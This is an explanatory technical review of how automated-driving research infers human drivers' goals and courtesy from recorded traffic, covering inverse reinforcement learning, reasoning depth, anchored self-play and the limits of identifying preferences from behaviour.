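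The result depends heavily on the alternative. They consider three alternatives: the car isn't there, it does everything it can to help, or it carries on as before. Suppose the joining driver in the earlier table would score 9 if the motorway driver weren't there. Compared with that, the joining driver's score is 7 lower if the motorway driver keeps speed and 2 lower if the motorway driver yields, so yielding leaves the joining driver 5 better off. The motorway driver gives up 2 by yielding, so yields if λ is above 0.4, the tangent of 21.8°. With this alternative, the two measures agree.

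If the alternative is that the motorway driver carries on as before, the joining driver would score 2 anyway. Keeping speed therefore causes no inconvenience and yielding earns no credit, so the motorway driver never yields, however large λ is. Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation where a person turned right across an automated car's path. The car let the person go first under the two generous alternatives but went first when the alternative was to carry on.

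To find out whether people drive courteously, Sun and colleagues took 153 lane changes from NGSIM recordings of a motorway near San Francisco. They ran IRL on 100 of them twice, once with ordinary features such as speed, comfort and distance from other cars, and once with courtesy added. On the other 53 lane changes, the objective with courtesy produced paths that were significantly closer to the real ones and left more room for the driver behind.

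This is good evidence that drivers consider the people they cut in front of, but it doesn't reliably show how much they value anything in particular. Adding courtesy to the model reduced the weight on keeping to the speed limit by a factor of about 100 and raised the weight on avoiding jerky acceleration by a similar factor. The same 100 lane changes therefore gave very different estimates of what drivers want, depending on whether the designer had thought to include courtesy.

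A car can also be courteous to one person at another's expense. In one simulation, an automated car had to move into the oncoming lane to get round an obstruction. With a large enough courtesy weight, it backed up to block the car behind it until an oncoming driver had passed. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be practical on real roads. They also warn that IRL may model human drivers well without giving the objective an automated car should have.

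### Reasoning about the other driver's reasoning

Equilibrium models assume that each driver has worked out what the other will do, knowing that the other has done the same, and so on without end. In *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021) object that people rarely think this far. They also criticise methods that fix in advance who leads and who follows, because these methods assume each driver already knows the other's recorded path.

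In this model, people reason to different depths. A driver at depth 0 treats other cars as stationary objects and chooses whatever action looks best in the short term. A driver at depth 1 responds as if everyone else is at depth 0, and a driver at depth 2 responds as if everyone else is at depth 1.

Suppose that any driver at depth 0 in the earlier table just carries on. A motorway driver at depth 1 expects the joining driver to go, and yields even if completely selfish, because 8 is better than −50. A joining driver at depth 2 expects that yield and goes. But if both drivers are at depth 1, each expects the other to carry on, so the motorway driver yields while the joining driver waits, and neither benefits. A driver who yields may therefore care about the other driver, or may believe that the other driver isn't paying attention.

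Nobody can observe a driver's depth of reasoning directly, so Tian and colleagues' program infers it together with the reward. It starts with every depth equally likely and updates the probabilities after each action, as Bayesian IRL does with rewards. It then adjusts the reward weights to make the recorded behaviour more probable, recalculates the depth probabilities with the new weights, and repeats.

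Tian and colleagues trained the program on 30 real merges and tested it on 15 others. It matched 93% of the drivers' decisions about whether to yield, compared with 73% for a version that put every driver at depth 1 and 60% for a leader–follower method. These percentages are equivalent to 14, 11 and 9 of the 15 merges, so chance could explain much of the difference. In one test merge, the depth-1 version produced the standoff described above, with both cars giving way until one had to merge because its lane was ending.

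The program also inferred different goals depending on how deeply it assumed drivers reason about one another. With varied depths, the merging driver balanced progress, comfort and safety, while the driver with right of way put more weight on progress and comfort. Tian and colleagues think the driver with priority was leaving safety to the other. When the program assumed depth 1 for everyone, both drivers seemed to care mainly about safety and comfort.

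This method takes a lot of computation even for two cars. Tian and colleagues described them with a grid of 250,000 states, and adding a third car with 50 possible positions and five speeds would multiply that by 250. They also assumed each driver's depth stays constant during a merge, although they noticed that some drivers in the data seemed to compete for an advantage at the start.

Haynam and colleagues simplify the calculation by averaging over the other drivers' likely actions. If the motorway driver yields with probability p, the joining driver expects 7p − 50(1 − p) from going and p + 2(1 − p) from waiting, so going is better only if p is above about 0.90. The joining driver now faces a one-person problem, so the program can apply a one-person IRL method to each driver while it keeps updating its estimates of how the others behave.

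Haynam and colleagues tested this method on a simulated junction with four cars and on two games, including one in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn a joint reward for each soup they deliver. They report that it often outperformed earlier multi-agent methods by more than two to five times, on measures that included how well it recovered the true rewards. All the demonstrations came from trained programs, so the researchers knew the true rewards, which they would not know for human drivers.

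### Acting to find out what the other driver wants

Drivers also learn about each other while they act. Someone who wants to change lanes may drift towards the lane marking to see whether the car behind makes room. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) model this in *Pride and Prejudice* by rewarding the driver for making their own intention clear, which they call pride, and for prompting the other driver to reveal theirs, which they call inquiry. The driver's objective also includes their ordinary interests and the effect on the other car.

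How much a driver can learn by testing another driver depends on how differently selfish and prosocial people would respond. Suppose the other driver is equally likely to be either type and, as in the earlier example, would make room with a probability of 12% if selfish and 89% if prosocial. Drifting towards the line then provides about half a bit of information on average, while a full bit would settle which type the other driver is. Staying in the middle of the lane provides no information, because both types would carry on as normal.

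One NGSIM driver slowed down early before changing lanes in front of another car. Li and colleagues' model chose a similar action, which scored slightly lower on self-interest than speeding up in the same lane (4.06 against 4.18) but much higher on inquiry (1.78 against 0.91). The version of the model without communication sped up in the same lane.

The study used 42 carefully selected lane changes. For lane changes that drivers had to make, the communication terms reduced the error in predicted position after three seconds by 14.7%, from 1.72 to 1.46 metres. The abstract's figure of "up to 20%" refers to the scenes used for training. For optional lane changes, the improvement on test scenes was about 7%.

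Even the test figures may be too favourable. Li and colleagues cut each interaction, typically about 15 seconds long, into 50 three-second scenes, using 35 for training and 15 for testing. The scenes must overlap heavily, so much of the test data probably also appeared in the training data.

The fitted weights suggest that most drivers avoid signalling their intentions clearly, especially in optional lane changes. The average weight on inquiry was close to zero, but it varied a good deal between drivers. To test whether the model's measures match people's judgments, Li and colleagues had ten drivers interact in pairs in linked simulators and then rate how clearly each had communicated. The ratings rose with the model's measures, up to a certain level of pride, but the evidence was weak (p-values of 0.07 and 0.08 for the two main relationships).

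### How much does a personal angle add?

*SocialTraj* uses its estimate of each driver's angle to predict the driver's next five seconds of movement from the previous three. It makes the prediction with a diffusion model, a neural network that starts with random noise and refines it step by step into a path. The network also receives the automated car's planned path, so its prediction can account for how the other driver might respond to that plan.

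Its average position error, measured using only the closest of several predicted paths, was 0.28 metres on NGSIM, compared with 0.35 for the best competing method, and 0.24 metres on highD, compared with 0.31. On another measure, its error five seconds ahead was 2.85 metres on NGSIM, compared with 3.33 for the best competitor, and 1.04 metres on highD, compared with 1.75.

The paper also reports what happens when the program gives every driver the same angle. The table shows average position errors in metres.

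| Angle used | NGSIM | highD |
|---|---|---|
| 0° for everyone | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 45° for everyone | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| 90° for everyone | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Estimated for each driver | 0.28 | 0.24 |

Estimating each driver's angle gave an error 3 or 4 centimetres lower than treating everyone as prosocial. Removing the automated car's own plan from the inputs raised the error to about 0.32 metres on NGSIM and 0.29 metres on highD. Including the plan therefore reduced the error by about as much as knowing how considerate the other driver was.

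### A trait or a summary of the moment?

The estimated angles change too quickly to describe someone's character. In one merge studied by Schwarting and colleagues, the driver in the target lane seemed selfish at first, more prosocial a few seconds later while dropping back to open a gap, and selfish again once the other car was in. During one merge in *SocialTraj*, a driver's estimated angle rose from about 0° to about 135° and then fell towards 22.5°, although the paper assumes angles stay constant during short interactions.

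An angle of 135° is also hard to believe, because its cosine is negative and the formula therefore describes a driver who wants to do badly for themselves. The paper calls this strong altruism, but the driver may just have been stuck in traffic with a gap in front. They were moving at only about 7 metres per second before the merge began and stayed slow while the other car moved in.

The inferred angle can change even when the driver's attitude doesn't. Suppose a driver at 15° meets two merging cars. Yielding to the first would reduce the driver's own reward by 1, and the driver yields. Yielding to the second would reduce it by 2, because a lorry is close behind and braking would be unpleasant, so the driver keeps speed. A program that leaves out the lorry and assumes a reduction of 2 both times infers an angle above 21.8° from the first decision and below 21.8° from the second. The difference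 between merging drivers and other drivers in Los Angeles could have a similar cause, since someone who is merging today may be in the main lanes tomorrow.

Some evidence from outside traffic suggests that SVO is a lasting trait. Schwarting and colleagues cite research in which people with prosocial angles volunteer more and give more to charity. But the NGSIM drivers did not take a laboratory test of SVO, so nobody knows whether their angles on the road match the ones a test would have given. Li and colleagues did find differences between drivers, but they fitted each driver's weights to a single lane change, so the differences could come from the occasion rather than the driver.

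A proper test would follow the same people through many encounters, estimate their angles from some and predict their behaviour in the rest. NGSIM and highD record each driver too briefly for such a test, but logs from customer-owned cars could support one, at least for the people who drive those cars.

Whether the angle is a trait of the driver matters little for predicting the next few seconds. A car deciding whether to merge needs to know how accommodating the other driver is being now, and a continually updated estimate can help even if it partly reflects the traffic. The distinction would matter if the car saved the angle and relied on it the next time it met that driver, when yielding might be much worse for them.

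## Are logs enough to make a machine that cooperates with people?

A car can better predict another driver's next move by estimating how accommodating that driver is being, but this doesn't make the car cooperate. If it correctly predicts that the driver behind will brake, it can use that prediction to cut in. Cooperation on the road requires each party to keep adjusting to the other until they reach an outcome that works for both.

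A machine can also resemble people without coordinating with them. Suppose two drivers often meet at a narrow bridge. They watch each other to settle who goes first, and each goes first half the time. A program that copies only this frequency decides at random whether to go, with even odds. If two such programs meet, both go a quarter of the time and both wait another quarter, although each program's record looks just like a human driver's.

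Landolfi and Dragan (2018), in *Social Cohesion in Autonomous Driving*, built a simulated car that copies whatever the drivers around it agree on. From the car's ordinary driving reward, they subtracted a penalty for differing from its neighbours:

penalty = β × (distance from the neighbours' average behaviour) / (variance of the neighbours' behaviour)

β is a weight, and the variance measures how much the neighbours differ from one another. The copying penalty for the same departure from their behaviour is 100 times as large when the variance is 0.01 as when it is 1, so the car follows its neighbours closely only when they all do the same thing. It swerved when the cars ahead swerved round a stalled vehicle that it could not detect, but it also followed three cars off the motorway at the wrong exit. People in the user studies would tolerate such mistakes in return for fewer collisions. However,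 the penalty does not account for how the neighbours would respond to the car.

### Why log replay is a weak test of coordination

In log replay, the other road users repeat movements that were responses to the human driver the program has replaced. Suppose that driver drifted towards the next lane and the driver behind slowed down to make room. In the replay, the car behind slows down at the same moment even if the program waits instead of changing lanes. A program that gives no sign that it is about to move over gets the same gap as one that signals clearly, so the test can't show how a person would have reacted to either.

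Replayed cars can run into the program's car if it drives more slowly than the original driver did, so researchers often count only at-fault collisions, in which the program's car is moving towards a vehicle in front of it. This avoids blaming the program unfairly, but it also leaves out collisions in which the program's car brakes for no good reason and is hit from behind. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) limited their replay tests to two seconds, because a replay becomes less realistic the longer the recorded person fails to react.

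A program can even become good at driving in replayed traffic in a way that makes it worse at driving in traffic that reacts. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained some policies entirely against replayed traffic. These policies had an at-fault collision rate of 0.2–0.3% in replay, but 0.8–1.2% when copies of the same policy controlled all the road users.

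### Compounding error in imitation

In the earlier example of a program making five decisions a second, mistakes built up. This compounding error appears only when the program's own actions determine what it sees next. Rahmani and colleagues call this closed-loop use, in which the program receives a new observation at every step. In open-loop use, the program produces a fixed trajectory from one starting observation.

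Cornelisse and colleagues measured how much compounding error matters. They cloned a policy from 30 minutes of human driving and tested it on new scenes. The policy's predicted action was close to the recorded one 87% of the time. But when it drove in replayed traffic, it reached its destination without colliding or leaving the road in only 37% of scenes. For a policy cloned from 30 hours of driving, the figures were 95% and 67%.

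More training data reduces at-fault collisions, but slowly. SMART, a more sophisticated imitation model that predicts each road user's next short movement, had an at-fault collision rate of 12.5% after training on 30 minutes of data and 3.3% after 30 hours. The version trained on the whole Waymo dataset, about 52 days of driving, reached 1.6%, so halving the rate took about 40 times as much data.

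### Self-play and conventions that people don't share

Self-play reduces compounding error because the program practises in the situations its own driving produces, including those that follow a mistake. Cornelisse and colleagues trained a program this way for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving. It earned 1 point for reaching its destination, lost 1 for colliding or leaving the road, and received no other reward.

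A reward this simple is enough in chess, where one player's gain is the other's loss and a strong program doesn't need to share customs with its opponent. In driving, many different customs work equally well as long as everyone follows the same one. Keeping left is as safe as keeping right if all cars do it, and copies of one policy may settle on either side.

The earlier game between a motorway driver and a joining driver had two equilibria. Suppose self-play settles on the one in which the joining car always goes and the motorway car always yields. Copies of the program do well with each other, scoring 7 and 8. But if 30% of human motorway drivers keep their speed, a joining program that always goes will average 0.7 × 7 − 0.3 × 50 = −10.1, while one that waits would average 1.3.

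Self-play can also produce unnaturally fast driving. In Cornelisse and colleagues' training, rewards shrank by 1% for each tenth-of-a-second step of delay, so arriving after 38 steps was worth 0.68 points and arriving after 64 was worth 0.53. The policy took 38 steps on average, while a version they kept close to human driving took 64. On average, the faster policy was 13 metres ahead of or behind the recorded driver's position along the route, and the slower one was less than 6 metres away.

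Engineers can correct such habits by adding terms to the reward, but this requires the hand-tuning that learning from logs was supposed to avoid. Cornelisse and colleagues point to GIGAFLOW, an earlier self-play system that needed nine individually tuned terms to drive naturally.

### Anchoring self-play to the logs

A policy learned from logs can provide the customs while self-play provides the practice. The designer first trains an imitation policy, called the anchor, and freezes it. A new policy then learns by self-play to maximise

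expected task reward − λ × (KL divergence between the new policy and the anchor)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. It is zero when the two policies give every action the same probability, and it grows as they move apart:

KL(π, ρ) = Σ π(a) ln(π(a) / ρ(a)), summed over every action a

Here π is the new policy and ρ is the anchor. For a single decision, the same steps as in the maximum-entropy derivation give the best policy:

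π(a) = ρ(a) exp(r(a)/λ) / Z

where r(a) is the task reward for action a, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new policy starts from what people do and shifts towards actions that earn more. The higher the weight λ, the smaller the shift.

Suppose the anchor copies the drivers in the earlier example of 100 logs, and the task reward counts only progress, giving 0.5 for staying behind the lorry, 0.9 for the wide gap and 1.0 for the tight gap. The table shows how often the best policy would choose each option.

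| Weight λ | Stay | Wide gap | Tight gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.02 | 0% | 4% | 96% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 68% | 31% |
| 1 | 22% | 66% | 12% |
| Very large | 30% | 60% | 10% |

With no penalty, the program always squeezes into the tight gap, and with a very large one it imitates the anchor, including the anchor's mistakes. The log does not determine which penalty weight in between is best, so the designer has to choose it.

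The penalty also depends on the order of the two policies in the formula. The formula above puts the new policy first, which gives a severe penalty for doing things that people almost never do. Putting the anchor first would instead give a severe penalty for never doing things that people often do. If people yield half the time at some junction and the program never yields, the penalty is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 with the new policy first, but infinite with the anchor first.

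### SPACeR uses a large anchor

*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) anchored self-play to an imitation model trained on about 500,000 nine-second Waymo scenes. The anchor receives data on the whole scene, while each simulated driver receives data only on what is within 50 metres. The formula comparing the new policy with the anchor puts the new policy first. The new policy also earns a reward for choosing actions to which the anchor assigns a high probability.

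Chang and colleagues measured resemblance with the realism score from Waymo's simulation challenge. The program simulates each scene 32 times, and the score is higher when the recorded speeds, distances between vehicles and positions on the road are likely outcomes of those simulations. The table also shows the average position error in metres for the simulation closest to the recording.

| Method | Realism | Position error |
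|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | 0.710 | 12.7 |
| Self-play anchored to a small cloned policy | 0.716 | 12.3 |
| SPACeR | 0.741 | 4.1 |
| SMART | 0.720 | 1.8 |
| CAT-K (SMART with closed-loop training) | 0.766 | 1.5 |

SPACeR was much more realistic than self-play alone, but less realistic than the best imitation model. Chang and colleagues report that it collided and left the road less often than either imitation model. It was about 50 times smaller than CAT-K and simulated nearly ten times as many scenes per second.

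Most of the gain in realism came from the KL penalty. Adding it to a reward for reaching the destination gave a score of 0.73, while adding only the reward for likely actions gave 0.69. A reward for likely actions favours the single most common choice, so in the lorry example it would push the program to take the wide gap every time, although 40% of drivers did something else. Even a weak anchor, with a realism score of 0.636, produced a policy that scored 0.732.

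The realism score is a flawed measure of human-like driving. In one scene, the recorded car turned into a car park, while SPACeR's car drove straight on without leaving the road and received a low score for its use of the map. In other scenes, sensor noise made recorded vehicles appear to collide, and programs lost marks for avoiding the collision. The score measures how closely a program matches one recording, but a sensible driver may have had several reasonable options.

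Chang and colleagues also tested several dozen other driving programs, called planners, in replayed traffic, in CAT-K's simulated traffic and in that of their own simulator, SPACeR. The planners' scores in SPACeR's traffic agreed less with their replay scores than their scores in CAT-K's traffic did. Chang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that SPACeR's drivers react more. But random noise would also lower the agreement, so this result alone doesn't show that the simulated drivers react as people would.

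### How much human driving does the anchor need?

Cornelisse and colleagues tested how little human driving an anchor needs. They cloned anchors from 10 minutes, 30 minutes, 3 hours and 30 hours of driving, then used each in self-play with a fixed weight of 0.075 and the anchor first in the formula. The table compares the 30-minute version with self-play alone and with SMART. The collision rates come from 10,000 scenes held out of training.

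| Method | Human driving copied | At-fault collisions in replay | Collisions among copies | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.680 |
| Anchored self-play | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.725 |
| SMART | 52 days | 1.6% | 6.1% | 0.755 |

SMART resembled human driving most closely, but its copies collided with one another far more often than copies of the other two policies did. Anchored self-play had the fewest collisions on both measures. Its at-fault collisions were also milder. The share involving a change in speed of more than 15 miles per hour fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. The at-fault rate changed little with more human data, from 0.6% with 3 hours to 0.8% with 30 hours.

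But the 30-minute anchor barely changed the car's overall success rate. The car reached its destination without colliding or leaving the road in 96.8% of replayed scenes with the anchor and 96.7% without it. With the anchor, it caused fewer collisions but left the road more often (1.4% of scenes against 0.6%). With only 10 minutes of human driving, the success rate fell to 94.1%.

The 30-minute figure also understates how much recorded data the method used. It counts only the driving that the anchor copied, which came from expert drivers in Waymo's own vehicles. Self-play used maps, starting positions and destinations from up to 50,000 recorded scenes, or about 125 hours of traffic. Each destination was where a real road user had ended up. When Cornelisse and colleagues used only ten of these scenes with the same 30-minute anchor, the at-fault collision rate was 14%.

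Many of the test scenes required little coordination, so the researchers also selected the 200 in which the car's path crossed other paths most often. In these scenes, the at-fault rate in replay was 2.6% for self-play with the 30-minute anchor, 4.9% for self-play alone and 2.7% for SMART. Anchoring still helped, but anchored self-play's lead over SMART had shrunk to 0.1 percentage points.

In another test on these 200 scenes, the surrounding cars used a standard formula to brake and keep a safe gap. The at-fault rate was 3.8% for self-play alone, 2.8% with the 30-minute anchor and 3.6% with the 3-hour anchor, each with a margin of 0.4 points. The evidence for anchoring is weaker when the other cars react, although these cars don't negotiate as people do.

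The gains from small anchors also differ between the two studies. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, an anchor cloned from the full dataset raised realism only from 0.710 to 0.716, while Cornelisse and colleagues saw a rise from 0.680 to 0.725 with 30 minutes of driving. Chang and colleagues used a weight of 0.01 with this anchor because larger weights made training unstable, and they trained for 1 billion steps instead of 20 billion. Either difference could explain the gap.

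Neither study tested its policies with people. Cornelisse and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how well their results would carry over to real roads.

### A crossing game with real people

Yang and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University, did test their programs with people, though in a much simpler setting. They first recruited 96 participants, who played 3,456 games against one another. In each game, one player controlled a pedestrian and the other a vehicle, and both moved along fixed paths that crossed. The players could only speed up, slow down or hold their speed.

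Each player started with 50 points and lost about 17 for every second spent changing speed, up to a total of 50. The first to cross gained 50. If they collided, the vehicle's player scored −100 and the pedestrian's player −150. For example, if the vehicle accelerated for one second and crossed first while the pedestrian held a steady speed, the players would score 83 and 50, for a combined score of 133, compared with −250 for a collision.

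By comparing games with high and low combined scores, Yang and colleagues identified three principles of good coordination:

- *Outcome predictability* means that it soon becomes clear who will go first. They trained a network to estimate the chances of each player crossing first and of a collision, and measured how long the outcome stayed uncertain.
- *Value alignment* means that one player pushes ahead while the other gives way. They estimated each player's social value orientation and found that the two angles added up to about 90° in the best games.
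- *Advantage awareness* means that the player with the better starting position or speed usually goes first. The vehicle also tends to go first because its player has less to lose in a collision.

The angles are a rough measure of consideration. Yang and colleagues calculated them from distance and speed, so a player who slows down out of hesitation looks considerate.

They then gave the three principles to a language model as instructions. The model was too slow to play live, so they trained a small network to copy its decisions. Another 24 participants each played 72 games against this program and three comparison programs, without knowing that all their opponents were programs. Together, a person and this program scored nearly four times as much as a person and a program given only a description of the game, and 43% more than two people scored on average.

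The people gained more than the program did, compared with games between two people, where each player averaged about 42 points. Participants averaged 68 points against the program with the principles, and the program averaged about 52, calculated from the reported percentages.

Much of this improvement came from avoiding collisions. One comparison program had instructions to prioritize avoiding collisions over crossing first. The reported percentages imply that its combined score was already about 28% above that of human pairs, and the three principles raised the score by another 12%. A pair that collided scored 383 points less than in the smooth crossing above, so even a small reduction in collisions had a large effect on the score. The fourfold figure is large partly because the program with only a description of the game averaged little more than 30 points.

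People may also take risks with points that they would not take in front of a real car. Yang and colleagues paid participants according to their final ranking, so helping an opponent could cost a player money. The preset payoffs also influenced the norms. The program learned that a vehicle may be more assertive because the pedestrian loses more in a collision. At a real zebra crossing, that rule would encourage cars to take priority from pedestrians, who are entitled to it.

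### Can demonstrations reveal norms?

Yang and colleagues conclude that a program cannot learn the logic of human coordination by imitating trajectories. They trained four imitation programs on the human games, and none scored as well as the program with the three principles. The imitation program trained only on the best games did worse than those trained on a wider range of games. The researchers suggest it had never learned to recover when coordination failed, which is also how compounding error arises.

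These results show that one kind of imitation worked less well than explicit instructions, but not that the recordings lacked the necessary information. Yang and colleagues found the principles in the same recordings by comparing games that went well with games that went badly. Even a perfect imitation of the average player should score only about average, so it would probably have lost to a program that outscored human pairs. The imitation programs also played only against other programs, so the study doesn't show how well they would have coordinated with people.

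Because the payoffs were set, the researchers knew what every outcome was worth to each player and could rank the games by success. A driving log doesn't record what outcomes are worth to the people involved.

Yang and colleagues did not test whether IRL could learn the norms. It might do better than imitation if the designer included suitable features. Yang and colleagues report that the three principles also improved coordination when used as reward terms in reinforcement learning. Adding courtesy to the reward function helped Sun and colleagues predict lane changes. A designer could measure how long it stays unclear who will go first, and use IRL to estimate from logs how much drivers care about keeping that time short.

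## When does recorded behaviour give a false picture of what people want?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) could in principle estimate how much drivers care about making it clear who will go first. But a driver who leaves this unclear may not have noticed the other car. To interpret a driving log, a program needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how a person's goals and beliefs produce actions. If that model is wrong, the program can infer a goal the person never had. Even if the model is right, several goals may fit the log equally well.

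### Different goals, same behaviour

A reward function is *identifiable* if unlimited data could single it out. A program that assumes perfect choices can never rule out the all-zero reward. Assuming noisy choices solves this problem, because people who cared about nothing would then choose at random, and the drivers in the earlier example of 100 logs did not.

The noisy-choice rule is also ambiguous, because the probability of a choice depends only on β times the reward. Doubling all the weights and halving β leaves every prediction unchanged. This is harmless for a single driver, since the ranking of the options stays the same. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a program can assume any value of β and still rank all policies correctly. But the ambiguity matters when a program compares people. If one driver's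 fitted weights are twice as large as another's, that driver may care twice as much or choose twice as consistently.

Rewards can also differ in their timing without affecting behaviour. Suppose a program adds 90 points for entering a side road and deducts 100 for leaving it one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later 100 counts as 90, so the two changes cancel and the driver chooses as before. These changes have the same form as the h terms in AIRL's score, with h equal to 100 on the side road and zero everywhere else. Rawat and Rust note that rewards that differ only in h lead to the same behaviour.

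These rewards stop being interchangeable when conditions change. Suppose the side road becomes so busy that half of the drivers who try to turn into it have to carry on along the main road. Drivers still get the bonus of 90 for trying, but only half of them then lose the 100. Turning is now worth 45 points more under the altered reward than under the original. A program using the altered reward could therefore predict current traffic perfectly but do badly once the roads change.

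This problem is common because recorded behaviour supplies far fewer numbers than a program must infer. With ten states and two actions, a policy consists of ten independent probabilities, but Rawat and Rust count 211 numbers in the discount factor, rewards and beliefs that produced it. They also point out that a program can always fit the recorded behaviour perfectly by setting each action's reward to the logarithm of how often people take it, which amounts to assuming that people want to do whatever they do.

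Economists usually get a single answer by adding assumptions. They may assume that people's beliefs match the real probabilities, that the discount factor is known, and that one action in each state has a known reward. Rawat and Rust warn that the last assumption is not harmless. If it is wrong, the model still fits the log perfectly, but its rewards will be wrong and its predictions for new conditions may be wrong too.

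More varied evidence can replace some of these assumptions. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof that a program can identify a person's reward, up to a constant, by observing them in two environments where the same actions have different enough effects. Dry and icy roads might be two such environments, if drivers know how slippery the ice is.

### Goals and irrationality

All of these methods assume that people tend to choose what is better for them. Without that assumption, a much wider range of goals could explain the same behaviour. Suppose three drivers usually stay behind a lorry when the next lane is busy. One dislikes being close to other cars and usually acts on that preference. Another enjoys being close to them but usually acts against that preference. The third has no preference and stays out of habit. Their logs could be identical in every situation, so collecting more of them would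 not show which driver has which preference.

The first two drivers look the same because the noisy-choice formula depends on β times the reward, and multiplying both by −1 leaves the product unchanged. A driver with a negative β reliably does what they like least.

According to Skalse and Abate's summary, Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that a program cannot learn both a reward function and a behavioural model from a single set of data by choosing the pair that is simplest overall. The example of the three drivers suggests why. The rule "always picks the worst" is about as simple as "always picks the best", and a habit with no goal behind it may be simpler than either.

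A designer therefore has to assume something the log can't show, such as that drivers would rather not crash. Asking people doesn't avoid this, because their answers are also behaviour, and the designer has to assume that they mostly say what they mean.

Some explanations of driving behaviour are easy to reject, such as the idea that motorists are trying to crash and failing. Less extreme explanations are harder to tell apart. A driver who speeds home at night may enjoy speed, underestimate the risk, or speed out of habit and regret it later. A program that treats speeding as a free and informed choice rules out the last two explanations before it processes any data.

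### Mistakes and pressures that look like preferences

Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks from home to a café that has already closed. A program that assumes people know everything relevant can't conclude that this person wanted a drink, since they would have known the café was closed, so it may infer that they wanted a walk. In another example, someone takes a drug that is widely known not to work. They may believe that it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want its side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference.

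Some mistakes are hard to represent even in a program that allows for people's limited knowledge. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a program that infers goals from the keys people press on their laptops. If someone keeps forgetting their passwords, the program might infer that the person intends to keep resetting them. Forgetting is hard to model because people forget some strings of characters and not others.

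A missing feature can have a similar effect, even when the driver knows exactly what they are doing. For example, a log might not record the weather. On dry days, the average closeness to cars in the next lane is 0.2 and drivers pull out 80% of the time. On wet days, traffic is denser, the average closeness is 0.4, and they pull out 50% of the time. Under the noisy-choice rule with β at 1, the score for pulling out falls from ln 4 ≈ 1.39 to 0. If a program attributes the whole fall to closeness, it calculates a weight of 1.39 / 0.2 ≈ 6.9. But if rain by itself lowers the score by 1, the true weight is only 0.39 / 0.2 ≈ 1.9. For a dry day with a closeness of 0.4, the program would predict that drivers pull out 50% of the time, when they would do so about 73% of the time.

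Economists often interpret apparent randomness as a sign of missing information. In the models Rawat and Rust describe, each person always makes the best choice, but the choices look random because the researcher can't see everything the person considers. This approach works if the hidden influences are unrelated to the recorded ones. But in the example, rain and dense traffic occur together, so the program attributes the effect of one to the other.

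Inattention can make a careful driver look reckless. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated a driver on a small grid with traffic cones, parked cars and patches of ice. The driver wanted to reach a destination without hitting anything but tended not to notice ice, so it sometimes drove onto a patch and slipped. They then applied IRL to 100 of these drives, giving the program the driver's true reward and letting it adjust the discount factor, the amount of randomness and an added bonus for driving on ice.

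Even with this freedom, the program could not reproduce the driving. The simulated driver had used two patches of ice between the cones about equally often, while the fitted policy used only the first and largely avoided the second. It also drove more erratically and sometimes failed to reach the destination. The program could not represent a driver who would have avoided the ice if they had seen it.

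Behaviour under social pressure is harder to classify as a mistake. Suppose someone drives at 50 kilometres per hour when alone and at 58 when a van follows closely, and a van is close behind in 70% of the recordings. Their average speed is then about 56. If the car has no rear sensor, a program could infer that they like driving at 56. With a rear sensor, it could compare the two situations and find that the driver speeds up only under pressure. That would help it predict their speed, but the driver might still want an automated car to hold 50 when a van is close behind.

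### Procrastination and long plans

Steinhardt and Evans described a case in which a program that assumes people are rational gets the wrong answer for days. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she can work, which has a utility of −1, or wait, which has a utility of 0. If she finishes, she later receives a reward R, minus a tiny amount for each day of delay. The program doesn't know R, which measures how much she cares about the task.

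If Alice were fully rational, she would do the work on the first day if R is well above 1, and never do it if R is below 1. Waiting saves her no effort and slightly reduces the reward. Instead, she does the work on the ninth day.

Psychologists explain this kind of delay by *hyperbolic discounting*, in which people give far more weight to today than to tomorrow but distinguish much less between two consecutive days further in the future. A common formula divides the value of an outcome d days away by 1 + kd, where k measures how impatient the person is.

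Suppose R is 2.4, k is 1, and the reward arrives the day after the work. Ignoring the tiny cost of delay, Alice sees the options like this:

- Working today is worth −1 + 2.4/2 = 0.2.
- Working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.4/3 = 0.3.

She therefore plans to work tomorrow. The next morning she makes the same comparison and postpones the work again. On the last day, the only alternative is to give up the reward, so she works. She values the reward more than twice as much as she dislikes the work, but for eight days she behaves like someone who doesn't care about the reward.

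Steinhardt and Evans gave this behaviour to two programs. One assumed that Alice was rational apart from an unknown amount of random error. After six days of waiting, it gave a very high probability to R being below 1. When she finally worked, its average estimate returned almost to its starting value, because it now treated the entire sequence as random error, and random choices give no information about a person's goals. Someone who tossed a coin each day would have a 1 in 512 chance of waiting eight times and then working, but a nearly perfect planner would almost never do so.

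The other program included the possibility that Alice was a hyperbolic discounter, and it never assigned a high probability to her not caring about the task. Steinhardt and Evans note that the programs would differ more with a longer deadline.

Recorded behaviour can also mislead when people follow long plans, because a model that is wrong about what they want may predict their behaviour better than one that is right. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model based on the assumption that they enjoy boring work will predict their behaviour correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A model based on their actual goal could be right every day, but if small errors make it wrong on just two days, it will score 98% and rank lower when only predictions are judged.

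Short recordings make this harder to detect. A 100-day period contains 91 possible clips of ten consecutive days, and only one includes the final day. Internet companies follow some people for years, but Steinhardt and Evans point out that these records are systematically incomplete. A log may show a student reading course notes most evenings but not the exam or the internship that followed. Similarly, motorway footage often ends before a driver reaches their exit.

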